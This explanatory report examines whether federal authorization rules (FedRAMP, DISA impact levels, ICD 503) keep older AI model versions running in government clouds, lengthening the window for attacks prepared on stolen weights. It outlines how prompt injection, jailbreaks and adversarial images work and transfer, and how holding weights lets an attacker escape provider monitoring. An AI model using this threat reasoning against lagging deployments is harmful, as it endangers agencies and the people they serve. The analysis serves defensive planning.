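# Government Authorization Delays, Older AI Model Versions and Attacks Built on Stolen Weights

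## What is a stolen model version, and what is a government authorization?

Government offices in the United States may run AI models only in computing environments that have passed a security review. The review takes time, so a new version of a model can reach a government office later than it reaches the public, and the office may keep using an older version until then. Someone who has stolen a copy of the older version can study it in private, and attacks that exploit any weakness they find may keep working for as long as anyone runs that version. Whether the delay makes such attacks work for longer depends on both how people attack AI models and how governments approve software, which specialists mostly treat as separate subjects.

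### Weights, checkpoints and versions

A large AI model is a set of files full of numbers called *weights*, which training adjusts until the model's answers improve. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organization RAND on how to protect them, defines weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Whoever copies them skips the data collection, the research and the enormous computing bill needed to produce them. In RAND's phrase, stolen weights would give an attacker "direct access to the crown jewels" of a developer's work.

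Weights are also an unusually compact target for theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with a laboratory's know-how, which is scattered across code, documents, chat channels and staff members' memories. Weights are a discrete digital artifact that a company can isolate on a few guarded servers. This makes them easier to defend, but a thief who gets the files gets the whole model, while a rival who learned the laboratory's training techniques would still have to train one.

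Developers save a model's weights many times during and after training, and each saved set is a *checkpoint*. A *version* is a dated release whose weights stay fixed while it is in service, and its *successor* is the version that replaces it in a given deployment. A stolen checkpoint may differ from the version customers use. If it was copied midway through training, it would resemble the released version without being identical to it, and an attack prepared on it might fail against that version. "Stolen version V" here means the best case for the attacker, in which the stolen checkpoint holds exactly the weights of a version in service.

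The main advantage of holding the weights is privacy. An ordinary user sends each prompt to the provider's computers, where the provider can log it, refuse it or close the account. In a September 2026 joint advisory on the copying of American models by Chinese companies, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) urged American developers to use these powers more aggressively. They recommend that developers look for anomalous prompts and accounts, share what they find with one another, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspects. These measures don't work against someone who runs the model on private machines. That person can repeat an attempt as often as the hardware allows, though hardware for the largest models is expensive.

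When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated a breach of its own systems in the summer of 2026, it first tried to analyze the attack logs with leading commercial models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recounts that the team then switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Running it on the company's own infrastructure avoided the blocks and kept the sensitive material in-house. A thief with a stolen model would also be able to run it without a provider blocking requests or receiving the data.

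In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) separates *white-box* attackers, who have full knowledge of a system, from *black-box* attackers, who have little or none and can usually only submit queries and read the results. Someone who steals a model's weights may fall slightly short of the strictest definition of white-box, which includes knowledge of the training data. This matters less for attacks on a finished model, because NIST describes white-box attacks at that stage as requiring knowledge of only the model's architecture and parameters.

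Stolen weights let an attacker search for a working attack more quietly and thoroughly, but this advantage is easy to overrate because there are other routes to a working attack. NIST notes that recent black-box methods can fool classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) with relatively few queries, typically under 1,000. Some real attackers use simpler methods. In one case NIST describes, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. In 100 of them, someone had tried to evade the detector with simple image edits that require no knowledge of the model.

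### Kinds of attack, and what it means for one to transfer

Three kinds of attack matter here:

- A *jailbreak* is a prompt that defeats a model's refusals, so that it answers a request it was trained to decline.
- A *prompt injection* is an instruction hidden in a document, web page or e-mail, which the model reads and then follows as though its user had given it.
- An *adversarial image* is a picture altered so that the model misreads it, often while a person sees nothing odd.

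Jailbreaks, hidden instructions and altered images are not equally useful to someone who already holds the weights. A thief who wants forbidden answers can get them from the stolen copy, and gains little by extracting the same answers from a government office's copy. The thief still lacks access to the office's files and correspondence, and its power to approve or send things. Hidden instructions and altered images matter more than jailbreaks for this question because they can arrive in the ordinary mail of an office that uses a model to read it. Jailbreaks still matter when the attacker is a legitimate user of the system who wants it to do something it should refuse.

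An attack prepared on one model sometimes works on another. This is called *transfer*, and researchers have relied on it for years. In the usual procedure described by NIST, the attacker prepares the attack on a substitute model they fully control, then tries it on the target, whose inner workings they can barely see. Work on image classifiers found that some alterations to images carry over even between networks of different design, apparently because models trained for the same task draw similar boundaries between categories. NIST cites research that traces success mainly to the target's own vulnerability and the substitute's complexity. Most of this evidence concerns image classifiers, and it may not hold unchanged for the language models that offices now use.

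A stolen checkpoint is the best possible substitute for a target that still runs the same version, because the weights are identical and the attack does not have to transfer between different models. A test on the stolen copy may still not match the result on a deployed system, which has additional safeguards such as content filters, operator instructions and limits on what the model may do. The thief may have none of these. The same attack can also harm two customers differently if they run the same version behind different filters.

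Once a successor replaces V, the attack works on the successor only if it transfers, so the added risk of staying on V depends on how well the attack transfers. If it transfers easily from each version to the next, public customers are still threatened after they upgrade, and an office that stays on V is hardly worse off than they are. An attack that works only on V stops threatening public customers the day V leaves public service, but it still works wherever someone runs V.

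### Authorization, government clouds and air-gapped networks

An *authorization* is a formal decision by a responsible official to accept the security risk of running a particular system. People in government also call it accreditation or an authority to operate (ATO). The official approves the system with known components in a known environment, so the authorization may not cover a new component.

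Most agencies rent space for AI instead of building their own data centers. They use a *government cloud*, a separate part of a commercial cloud reserved for government customers and their contractors. FedRAMP, a federal program, assesses such services once so that many agencies can rely on the result. An *air-gapped* network has no connection to the public internet. Classified work often takes place on these networks, and someone has to bring in each new model version, so updates can't appear overnight as they do on a public website.

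Suppose an agency that pays grants to farmers uses a model, version V, to summarize applicants' letters and scanned forms. The developer releases a successor that reads handwriting much better. A farmer can use it the same day, but the agency cannot, because its application runs in a government cloud where the provider does not yet offer the successor. The provider has to install the new version there and satisfy itself and the government that the existing approval covers it. The agency's own official may then want to review the change, and the staff will want to test the new version on last year's forms. The agency keeps using V in the meantime. If someone stole V's weights in the spring and spent the summer preparing a letter with hidden instructions designed for V, the agency may still be using V when the letter arrives.

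The example assumes that the model runs inside the government cloud, which has not always been the case. When GPT-4 was the leading model on offer, Microsoft described a government service whose large language models ran in its commercial cloud. Agencies kept their applications and data in Azure Government, Microsoft's government cloud, and sent only their queries to the commercial side over an encrypted private network. Microsoft still told agencies to obtain an interim authorization for testing and a full ATO for their own workloads. But because the model was in the commercial cloud, Microsoft could replace it on the commercial timetable.

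Authorization can keep an old version in use only where the government environment has its own copy of the model, or where an agency's approval names a particular version. An agency that uses the model through the commercial cloud may do just as much paperwork and still change versions when other customers do.

### The public record of stolen weights

Developers have reason to worry about theft. The RAND study lists 38 distinct ways to get at a developer's weights and, according to Irregular's summary in *Securing AI Model Weights*, judges how feasible each would be for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. It also sets out five levels of security to match. The study assesses what could happen, and there is much less evidence about what has happened.

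The closest case from 2026 involves Fireworks AI, which runs and customizes models for more than 10,000 business customers. It was breached twice in October. In the first breach, intruders used internal company credentials to get into customer accounts. In the second, they came in through an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's development machines. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, reported that the intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. A Chinese summary of the company's notice, 杨's *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026), specifically lists unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers.

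This differs considerably from the theft of a frontier model, meaning one at or near the most advanced level of its day. The weights belonged to customers of a hosting company, and unfinished weights are at best a poor match for any version later put into service. The intruders do not seem to have wanted them for study either. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that investigators blamed the first breach on a well-known criminal group with financial motives. Fireworks linked its troubles to a wave of "LLMjacking", in which criminals hijack a company's access to AI models and resell it. Google's investigators had seen fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day. Whoever controls a hijacked account can query the model many times for free, but has only an ordinary user's access, which the provider can cut off.

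The largest known campaigns to copy American models also used queries. In their September advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The companies used the answers to train their own models, which is called *distillation*. A distilled model has different weights from the original, so it is not a stolen checkpoint. It could perhaps serve as a substitute for preparing attacks, since NIST describes substitutes trained on a target's answers, but those attacks would have to transfer to the target model from the start.

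None of these incidents is a confirmed theft of a frontier developer's weights, and none reportedly involved using a stolen checkpoint against its owner's deployed systems. This is limited reassurance, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so a victim may never notice the theft, or may notice and not disclose it. An attack prepared in private would also look much like one found by luck. The stolen checkpoint is therefore best treated as a serious hypothetical, since no public case shows how well such attacks would work.

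### The claim under test

An attack's *useful life is* the period during which it is ready and faces a deployment it works on. We compare the same attack's useful life in public and government deployments, which depends on when V leaves each of them. If a government cloud receives V six months late and also retires it six months late, the exposure comes later, but it lasts longer only for an attacker who was not ready sooner.

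The claim is that an attack prepared on stolen version V stays useful longer against government deployments than against public ones, because authorization keeps V in service there. This is narrower than the general complaint that governments run old software. Agencies also keep old software for other reasons, including tight budgets, contracts and a reasonable dislike of changing something that works. If V stays in service for those reasons, faster authorization would not remove it.

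## What must be approved before a government office can use a new model version?

Before its staff can use a model, the grants agency in the earlier example needs a certification for the cloud service that hosts the model and an authorization for its own system. Defense offices and intelligence agencies add approvals of their own. Getting a service approved for the first time can be slow, but that does not by itself keep version V in use, because the agency already has V once those approvals are finished. How long V stays in use depends more on how each set of rules treats a change to a service that officials have already approved.

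### FedRAMP certification of the cloud service

FedRAMP, part of the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, certifies cloud services, not AI models. It can certify ChatGPT as a product, together with the computers, accounts and staff procedures behind it, but it does not certify each ChatGPT model separately. Until May 2026, FedRAMP called its decision an authorization. According to *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, it changed the word to avoid confusion with an agency's own authority to operate.

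Providers can choose between an older track, Rev5, and a newer one, 20x. Rev5 is named after the fifth revision of a NIST catalog of security controls, and providers on that track explain in writing how they meet each control. On the 20x track, which FedRAMP announced in March 2025, automated tests replace much of this writing. The tests check outcomes that FedRAMP calls Key Security Indicators, and higher classes of certification require more tests for each indicator.

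A provider applies by sending FedRAMP a package that describes the service, shows how it meets each relevant requirement and includes an example of the reports the provider will keep producing afterwards. The provider must have checked the package within the previous seven days, and for all but the lowest class an independent assessor must have completed an assessment within the previous three months (FedRAMP, 2026). On the program path, FedRAMP makes the decision without an agency sponsor. Rev5 providers can also take an agency path, on which an agency sponsors the service, completes its own authorization and sends FedRAMP the signed letter.

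Most of this examination concerns the environment around the model. The indicators that even an entry-level applicant must address include limits on network traffic, user account management, change logging and staff training. None of them measures how a model responds to a hidden instruction or an altered image. An agency that waits for a certification therefore gets some assurance about who can reach its data, but no test of whether the model is easy to attack.

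Certifications come in four classes, which in 2026 replaced the old Low, Moderate and High levels. Class A is new. It lets a provider that has recently passed another audit, such as the SOC 2 examination common in private business, enter the program while it works towards a higher class. Moving up requires a new certification. The 20x track is young: FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) set August 3 as the opening date for Class A applications and August 31 for Classes B and C, though some services already held certifications from an earlier pilot. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, gave these numbers for the track as of November 3, 2026:

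| Class | Old level | 20x certifications | AI products named |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None (new) | 7 | None |
| B | Low | 12, all from the pilot | Google's Gemini for Government |
| C | Moderate | 1 full, about 14 from the pilot | Perplexity (full), ChatGPT (pilot) |
| D | High | 0 | None |

The totals cover every kind of cloud product, including one from Flock Safety, a company best known for its license-plate cameras, so they are only an upper limit on the number of AI assistants in each class. Nearly 100 more products had begun the process, including one from Anthropic. The totals also leave out the Rev5 track, which includes every service now certified at Class D. In October 2026, FedRAMP (2026) was still asking for comments on the requirements for a Class D pilot under 20x.

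FedRAMP has also reviewed some AI services ahead of others. In August 2025 the council of federal chief information officers asked it to prioritize conversational AI for everyday office work, as GSA (2025) announced, and FedRAMP agreed within a week. To qualify under FedRAMP (2025), a service needs demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the council. It must also keep customers' data separate and be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months of acceptance. OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service to receive priority, and Perplexity followed in November, according to *Perplexity becomes second AI platform cleared for FedRAMP prioritization* (Nazzaro, 2025). OpenAI had planned to finish by early November 2025. A government shutdown lasted until November 12, and FedRAMP's listing for the product dates its certification to January 9, 2026. Priority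 moves up the review of a whole service but doesn't affect later model changes within it.

### The agency's own authorization

Even if a cloud service has a FedRAMP certification, an agency can't use it without an authority to operate from the agency's authorizing official, a senior employee. The official can rely on the FedRAMP package for the cloud service and concentrate on what the agency has added. In the grants agency, that means the application that reads farmers' letters, the staff accounts that can open it, and any access the application has to payment records. Access to payment records probably matters most for an attack through hidden instructions, since the harm depends on what the application can do.

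If the authorization names a specific model version, someone has to amend it before the office can move to a newer one, even if the newer version is already available in the same cloud. Broader wording may make the amendment unnecessary.

Outsiders can't easily tell how many agencies have authorized a given AI service. FedRAMP's public listing for ChatGPT showed one authorization in August 2026. But FedRAMP wrote, in a post that Will quotes, that agencies were already using its pilot products widely and that it lacked the data to show this properly.

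### Defense impact levels and provisional authorization

The Defense Department treats a FedRAMP certification as sufficient only for its least sensitive data. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) decides whether a cloud service may host defense work, and its approval, a *provisional authorization*, holds only up to a stated impact level. The office that runs a particular application, called the mission owner, then needs an authority to operate from its own authorizing official. According to Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2026), a vendor's guide, a provisional authorization allows a company to bid for contracts but does not authorize any specific workload.

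DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) lists what the examiners look for. They start from FedRAMP's controls and add others, which the department calls FedRAMP+. Little is added at IL2, and DISA's list of approved services has a standing entry for services with a FedRAMP Moderate authorization. At IL4 and IL5, which cover sensitive unclassified information, all provider staff with access to the systems must be "US persons", roughly citizens and permanent residents. At IL6, which goes up to Secret, they must be citizens with security clearances, and on-premises equipment must be kept in a room approved for storing classified material.

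At IL5 and IL6, the provider runs the service on dedicated infrastructure, and only people who have passed the required background checks can install a new version there. Some delay would remain at these levels even if officials approved every change on the day it was requested.

A few of the examinations are slow. If a provider wants defense customers to use its own service for managing encryption keys, the National Security Agency (NSA) evaluates that service, which takes at least three months. The evaluation affects how soon a cloud can open to defense customers, but the requirement does not tie it to a change of model. DISA's list also includes interim approvals for testing, marked as not authorized for operational use, so a listing does not prove that anyone is using the service for work.

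### Top Secret systems and ICD 503

DISA's requirements only cover systems up to the Secret level. Intelligence Community Directive 503 (ICD 503), which the Director of National Intelligence first issued in 2008, governs intelligence systems above that level. Under it, the head of each intelligence agency is responsible for the agency's systems and designates authorizing officials to decide whether to approve them. These officials weigh a system's security weaknesses against the agency's need for it, using technical standards that the intelligence agencies largely share with the rest of the government. Agencies are also supposed to accept one another's assessments where they can, to avoid repeating the work.

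ICD 503 is a set of general principles written well before anyone offered large language models as a cloud service. Each agency decides how much review a new version needs, and most of these procedures are not public. When a model reaches a Top Secret cloud late, an outsider usually can't tell whether the official, the installation work or the contract delayed it.

### The old rule: permission in advance

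The provider may now want to offer V's successor in a service that already has every approval it needs. NIST defines a significant change as one that is "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". FedRAMP's *Significant Changes* keeps the older procedure for reference. Under that procedure, a provider planning a significant change had to submit a *Significant Change Request* and wait for an agency's authorizing official to approve it. Only routine maintenance was exempt. The examples of changes that needed approval explicitly included adding a model to an approved AI service.

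The provider first met the official and presented an analysis of how the change might affect security. If they agreed that the change was more than routine, the provider hired an independent assessor to study it and write a test plan. The official reviewed the request and the plan together, and the provider could install the new model only after the official approved both. The assessor then tested the model and wrote a report. The official could still reject the result and have the provider fix the problems or go back to the previous version. For a small change, a letter from the assessor could sometimes replace the full plan and report.

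These steps set no deadline for the official to answer. National Law Review (2025) described the requirement as 30 days' notice and a request for approval, and said an agency could suspend or revoke a provider's authorization if it failed to submit a request. A provider with several agency customers could arrange for them to vote on requests jointly, so that it did not have to make the same case to each one.

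The procedure also encouraged companies to maintain separate government copies of their products, a side effect that may matter more here than the waiting itself. A company that sells one product to both banks and federal agencies won't keep its banks waiting while an official reads a test plan. It is easier to maintain a government copy that changes more slowly, and an old version can stay in use there after its public retirement. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) describes the need to ask permission as historically one of the biggest reasons for building government-only versions of cloud services.

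### The 2026 rule: notice, usually afterwards

The FedRAMP Consolidated Rules for 2026, which came out on June 24, replace the request with a *Significant Change Notification*. The provider classifies the change and notifies its customers, in most cases without asking for approval. FedRAMP justified this approach in a 2025 draft, arguing that an official who authorizes a cloud service has usually also authorized the provider to make changes in its customers' interest. A year earlier, the White House budget office's memo on modernizing FedRAMP, which *Significant Change Notifications* cites as authority, had called for a way of updating services that "does not require advance Government approval".

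Providers now sort each change by answering the questions in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026). For V's successor, the provider first asks whether the change is significant. It probably is, because a new model that will read agency documents could well affect security. The provider then asks whether the change would move the service to another certification class, which would require a new assessment. Installing a model doesn't change the service's class.

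Next, the provider asks whether the change is routine, like patching an operating system. Routine changes need no formal notice. FedRAMP counts replacing a faulty component with a better version of the same thing as routine, but only if the replacement runs exactly as the original did. That is difficult to promise for a new model version, even a minor update.

That leaves *transformative* and *adaptive* changes, and FedRAMP gives an AI example of each. It counts adding models to an approved AI service as adaptive, as long as this does not expose federal customer data to new services. A new AI-based capability is transformative if it affects federal data differently from the existing service, for instance by bringing in another company's service or by training on the data. Neither example was in the draft guidance FedRAMP published in May 2025.

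If the provider installs V's successor on the computers that already run V, and the farmers' letters follow the same path, the change is adaptive. The provider can put the model into service at once and has 10 business days after finishing the change to notify its customers. If the successor comes with a search tool that sends parts of the letters to an outside company, the change is probably transformative. The provider must announce its initial plans at least 30 business days (about six weeks) before it starts, and its final plans at least 10 business days before. It must also notify customers within five business days of finishing the change, and again within five business days of completing its security checks.

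The notices contain much the same information as the old request, including the reason for the change, its effect on customers and an analysis of the security impact, but no official has to answer them. An agency that dislikes a transformative change has six weeks to object or stop using the service. It may learn of an adaptive change two weeks after the new model goes live. FedRAMP can still require a provider under a corrective action plan to get approval in advance. In an emergency, a provider may make even a transformative change first and file the paperwork later.

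The provider has a reason to call borderline updates adaptive, because doing so avoids a six-week wait. FedRAMP can ask to see the records of how the provider chose the category, which is a fairly light check. The categories also depend more on data flows and security plans than on the model's behavior. A successor could follow instructions quite differently from V, or be much better at operating other software, and the update could still count as adaptive because the data stayed in the same place. An agency that cares about such differences has to test for them itself.

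For attacks prepared on a stolen copy of V, though, this leniency mostly helps the defender, because an office can switch to the successor sooner and so escape attacks that work only on V. The FedRAMP procedure adds no waiting time under the adaptive rule, so if V remains the newest version in a government cloud for months, the cause is something else, perhaps a shortage of suitable hardware there or the provider's own priorities.

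Adding the successor does not remove V, however. The two versions can run side by side, and a deployment pinned to V keeps using V. FedRAMP gives an example of adding models but none of retiring them. If removing V required customers to take on significantly different security duties, the provider might have to treat the removal as transformative and give the longer notice.

### When the notification rules take effect

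Providers on both tracks have been able to adopt the notification rules since July 4, 2026. Since that date, providers seeking their first 20x certification have had to follow them. Existing 20x holders must comply from January 1, 2027, with a grace period that ends at their first FedRAMP independent assessment begun after that day. On the Rev5 track, new applicants and existing holders must comply from January 1, 2027, with a grace period that ends on June 1, 2027. The rules cover Classes B, C and D, and FedRAMP intends the 2026 set to stay valid until the end of 2028.

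Some Rev5 providers switched sooner, after FedRAMP opened an earlier version of the notification process to them in February 2026. FedRAMP hoped that a majority would adopt it by the end of the year, but it was optional, so a Rev5 provider may still be asking permission for each new model in December 2026 and into the spring. An agency that needs Class D can't avoid this by choosing a 20x service, because no 20x services exist at that class.

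Most model versions that reached government clouds before 2026 did so under the old procedure, so their delays may be longer than those FedRAMP's rules will cause from mid-2027 onwards.

### What the rules leave to agencies and the Pentagon

FedRAMP's notification rules apply to cloud providers. They don't oblige an agency to use a new model, and an authorizing official can still insist on a review before the agency's application switches to it. FedRAMP expects these officials to have allowed for the risk that providers will change their services, and it has offered to help agencies align their policies with the budget office's memo. This may persuade some officials not to insist on a review, but an official who has to answer for the risk has little to gain from letting in a model that nobody at the agency has tried. If the grants agency runs V through the summer for this reason, the agency's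 own authorization process is extending V's life, and faster work at FedRAMP would not help.

Defense rules on changes are stricter. DISA's January 2025 guide requires providers to give 30 days' notice before a significant change. If a provider makes an unapproved change that affects risk, DISA's authorizing official can revoke the provisional authorization. DISA forwards the notice to every mission owner that uses the service, and they consider how the change would affect their own applications. Afterwards an assessor retests the service, this time including the additional defense controls. A provider whose FedRAMP status came through a civilian agency must also notify DISA directly, because otherwise the notice might never reach the Pentagon.

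The guide defines a significant change as one likely to affect a system's security state. A new model version could fit that definition, but does not necessarily do so. Cloud Security Alliance's *What Are the DoD Cloud Computing Security Assessment Requirements?* recommends that providers ask DISA and the mission owner whether a particular change qualifies. Its examples include new or upgraded hardware and changes to encryption modules. A much larger successor might need newer chips, and that hardware could make the update a significant change even if the model alone did not.

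It is unclear whether DISA now accepts notices after the fact, as FedRAMP does. One reason to think it should is that DISA describes its procedure as mirroring FedRAMP's and sends providers in the FedRAMP catalog to FedRAMP's own change process, which has since changed. But DISA mirrored the old procedure, including reviews by a joint board that FedRAMP has since replaced, and the 30-day notice and the threat of revocation are DISA's own requirements. Knox Systems reports a later edition of DISA's guide from December 2025, six months before FedRAMP published its Consolidated Rules. For IL4 through IL6, it is safer to assume that a provider still needs approval before it installs a new model. IL2 is probably closer to FedRAMP in practice, because the department relies heavily on FedRAMP's assessments there.

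Even under the stricter reading, 30 days is not long, and a provider that learns of a new version early could give notice before its public release. The notice period alone would not explain a gap of six months or a year at IL5 or IL6. The official might take much longer than 30 days to agree, for example, or the provider might put off the installation. Top Secret systems have no published notice period to compare with the actual delay, because FedRAMP's rules and DISA's guide don't apply to them and the official responsible under ICD 503 decides how much review a change requires.

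## How long do new versions take to reach government and classified clouds?

FedRAMP's strictest level did not cover GPT-4 until seventeen months after the model's public release. Anthropic's newest model as of September 2026 became available in a government cloud on the same day as elsewhere. The delay has clearly shrunk, but a few pairs of dates can make the change look more consistent than it is. Some versions never reach government clouds, and others arrive before they have the approval an agency needs.

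### Availability and authorization

The adoption lag ends on the day customers can first use a version in a given government environment. Officials may authorize the version there on the same day or months later. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers through a service called Bedrock. For GovCloud, its government cloud, AWS lists which models are available in each region on one page and which have FedRAMP and Defense Department approval on another. A contractor or a regulated company may be able to use a model as soon as it appears in GovCloud, but an agency that needs the approval has to wait for it.

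The table below gives both dates where providers have announced them. An approval marked "None announced" may still exist without a public notice. The availability dates can also be off by a few days. For example, AWS (2026) announced GPT-5.4 in GovCloud on June 3, but an AWS newsletter (2026) covering the second half of May already described the model as available there.

| Version | Public release | Environment | Available there | Authorized there | Days to availability | Days to authorization |
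|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 14, 2023 | Azure Government | Feb 6, 2024 (service opened) | Aug 12, 2024 | 329 | 517 |
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | Azure Government | Aug 12, 2024 | Aug 12, 2024 | 91 | 91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 20, 2024 | AWS GovCloud | Oct 31, 2024 | May 23, 2025 | 133 | 337 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 20, 2024 | AWS Top Secret | Jan 13, 2025 | None announced | 207 | – |
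| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 24, 2025 | AWS GovCloud | Jul 10, 2025 | By Jul 10, 2025 | 136 | At most 136 |
| GPT OSS | Aug 5, 2025 | AWS GovCloud | Apr 29, 2026 | Jun 25, 2026 | 267 | 324 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 29, 2025 | AWS GovCloud | Nov 10, 2025 | None announced | 42 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 11, 2025 | Azure Secret and Top Secret | Jan 15, 2026 | None announced | 35 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | Early Mar 2026 | AWS GovCloud | Jun 3, 2026 | Jun 25, 2026 | About 90 | About 110 |
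| GPT-5.4 | Early Mar 2026 | GenAI.mil | Aug 31, 2026 | By Aug 31, 2026 | About 180 | At most 180 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28, 2026 | AWS GovCloud | Jun 30, 2026 | None announced | 33 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Jun 30, 2026 | AWS GovCloud | By Jul 23, 2026 | None announced | At most 23 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna | Jul 9, 2026 | AWS GovCloud | Aug 24, 2026 | None announced | 46 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Jul 9, 2026 | Azure Government | Sep 9, 2026 | None announced | 62 | – |
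| Claude Fable 5.1 | Sep 1, 2026 | AWS GovCloud | Sep 1, 2026 | None announced | 0 | – |

### The early cases

Microsoft rents out OpenAI's models through its Azure OpenAI service. On August 12, 2024, Phillips (2024) announced in *Azure OpenAI, including GPT-4o, Approved as a Service within the FedRAMP High* that Azure Government's FedRAMP High authorization now covered this service. GPT-4 had been public for 517 days by then, and GPT-4o for 91. Both figures come from a single decision, so the difference between them cannot show that approval got faster, although *Frontier AI models reach government faster than ever*, an online compilation of release dates, presents it as a dramatic improvement. GPT-4's delay included the time Microsoft took to bring a whole new service into Azure Government and get it approved, while GPT-4o came out near the end of that process.

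The 517 days therefore mostly measure a service's first approval, and are a poor guide to how long an old version stays in use.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a better example of a model reaching a government cloud before it was approved. AWS's *Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku models are now available* (2024) dates its arrival in GovCloud to October 31, 2024, 133 days after its public release. FedRAMP High and IL4/5 approval took another 204 days, until May 23, 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025). By the time agencies that had waited for approval could use the model, its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had been publicly available for 88 days.

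With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, there was no longer a gap between arrival in GovCloud and approval. AWS's *Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2025) announced both together. But the model took 136 days to reach GovCloud, three days longer than its predecessor. AWS may have held it back until the approval was ready, which would have left contractors who didn't need the approval worse off than before.

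### Faster arrivals since late 2025

Since Claude Sonnet 4.5, AWS has brought Anthropic's models to GovCloud within weeks of release. Sonnet 4.5 took 42 days. Opus 4.8 took 33, based on the June 30 date in *Claude Opus 4.8 is now available in AWS GovCloud (US)* (2026) from AI Radar, an automated digest of AWS notices. Sonnet 5 took at most 23 days. Fable 5.1 opened in GovCloud on September 1, 2026, the same day as in AWS's standard US regions (AWS, 2026).

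These are dates of availability, and much less is public about authorization. GPT-5.4 received FedRAMP High and IL4/5 approval on June 25, 2026, 22 days after AWS announced it in GovCloud, compared with 204 days for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But when AWS (2026) reported GPT-5.4's approval in a newsletter, it described Opus 4.8 only as available, and the notice for Fable 5.1 mentions no approval. An agency that needs FedRAMP High could have had Fable 5.1 in its cloud on the first day without being allowed to use the model with its data.

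The new FedRAMP notification rules may have contributed to the speed, because they let providers add models to an approved service without asking first. But they probably don't fully explain it, since Sonnet 4.5 reached GovCloud in November 2025, months before FedRAMP opened the new process to Rev5 providers.

### Skipped versions and the wait for a successor

The table leaves out versions that never arrived, so it understates the delays. Sonnet 4.6 came to commercial Bedrock in February 2026 (AWS, 2026, weekly roundup), and Fable 5 followed in June (AWS, 2026). Neither seems to have launched in GovCloud. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also appears to be missing there, since GovCloud customers got GPT-5.4 in June and two of the three GPT-5.6 models in August. The third, Sol, is the most powerful. Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026) announced it for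 Azure Government two weeks after the other two reached GovCloud.

Skipping a version can hinder or help an attacker who has stolen weights, depending on which version was stolen. GovCloud probably had no copy of Sonnet 4.6, so an attack prepared on that model would have to transfer to another version. The skip would have helped a thief who took Sonnet 4.5, because customers had no newer Claude model to move to.

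How long an office has to stay on V depends on the lag of the model that replaces it. V's own lag only affects when the office starts using it. Public customers could move from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 from February 17, 2026. The next Claude model known to have reached GovCloud was Opus 4.8, on June 30, 133 days later. An office that wanted another model from the cheaper Sonnet line had to wait until July for Sonnet 5. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 both reached GovCloud soon after their public release, but GovCloud customers still had to stay on Sonnet 4.5 for more than four months longer than public customers, unless they were willing to switch to another company's model.

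Azure Government had a longer wait. In late April 2026, the newest OpenAI model on Microsoft's list for that cloud was GPT-5.1, in a version dated November 13, 2025. The original GPT-5 was not on the list. Public customers had been able to use GPT-5.2 since December 11, so Azure Government customers were at least 139 days behind. If Microsoft added nothing after April until GPT-5.6 arrived on September 9, the wait was 272 days.

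Microsoft's list identifies each model by a dated version, such as the November 20, 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was still offered in April 2026. The date matters to an attacker because one product name can cover several sets of weights. A stolen copy of an earlier GPT-4o would not have exactly matched the model Azure Government was running under that name.

### Classified clouds

Given the air gap and the clearances that installers need, one might expect the most secret networks to have the oldest models.

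The first generation arrived slowly. According to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025), the service received Top Secret authorization in early 2025 and IL6 approval, for Secret data, in early February, when GPT-4 was nearly two years old. As with FedRAMP, most of this wait was for authorizing a new service.

GPT-5.2 took about five weeks to reach Microsoft's air-gapped clouds for classified work, including Top Secret work. On January 15, 2026, Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure* (2026) reported that the model was available in both clouds and credited customer demand for "an accelerated release timeline". More than three months later, Azure Government, which handles unclassified work, still had nothing newer than GPT-5.1.

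AWS had already reversed the expected order once, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model was in AWS's Top Secret cloud on January 13, 2025, according to AWS News Feed (2025), 130 days before it had FedRAMP High approval in GovCloud. A Top Secret system doesn't need a FedRAMP certificate, so an intelligence agency doesn't have to wait for the civilian process to use a model.

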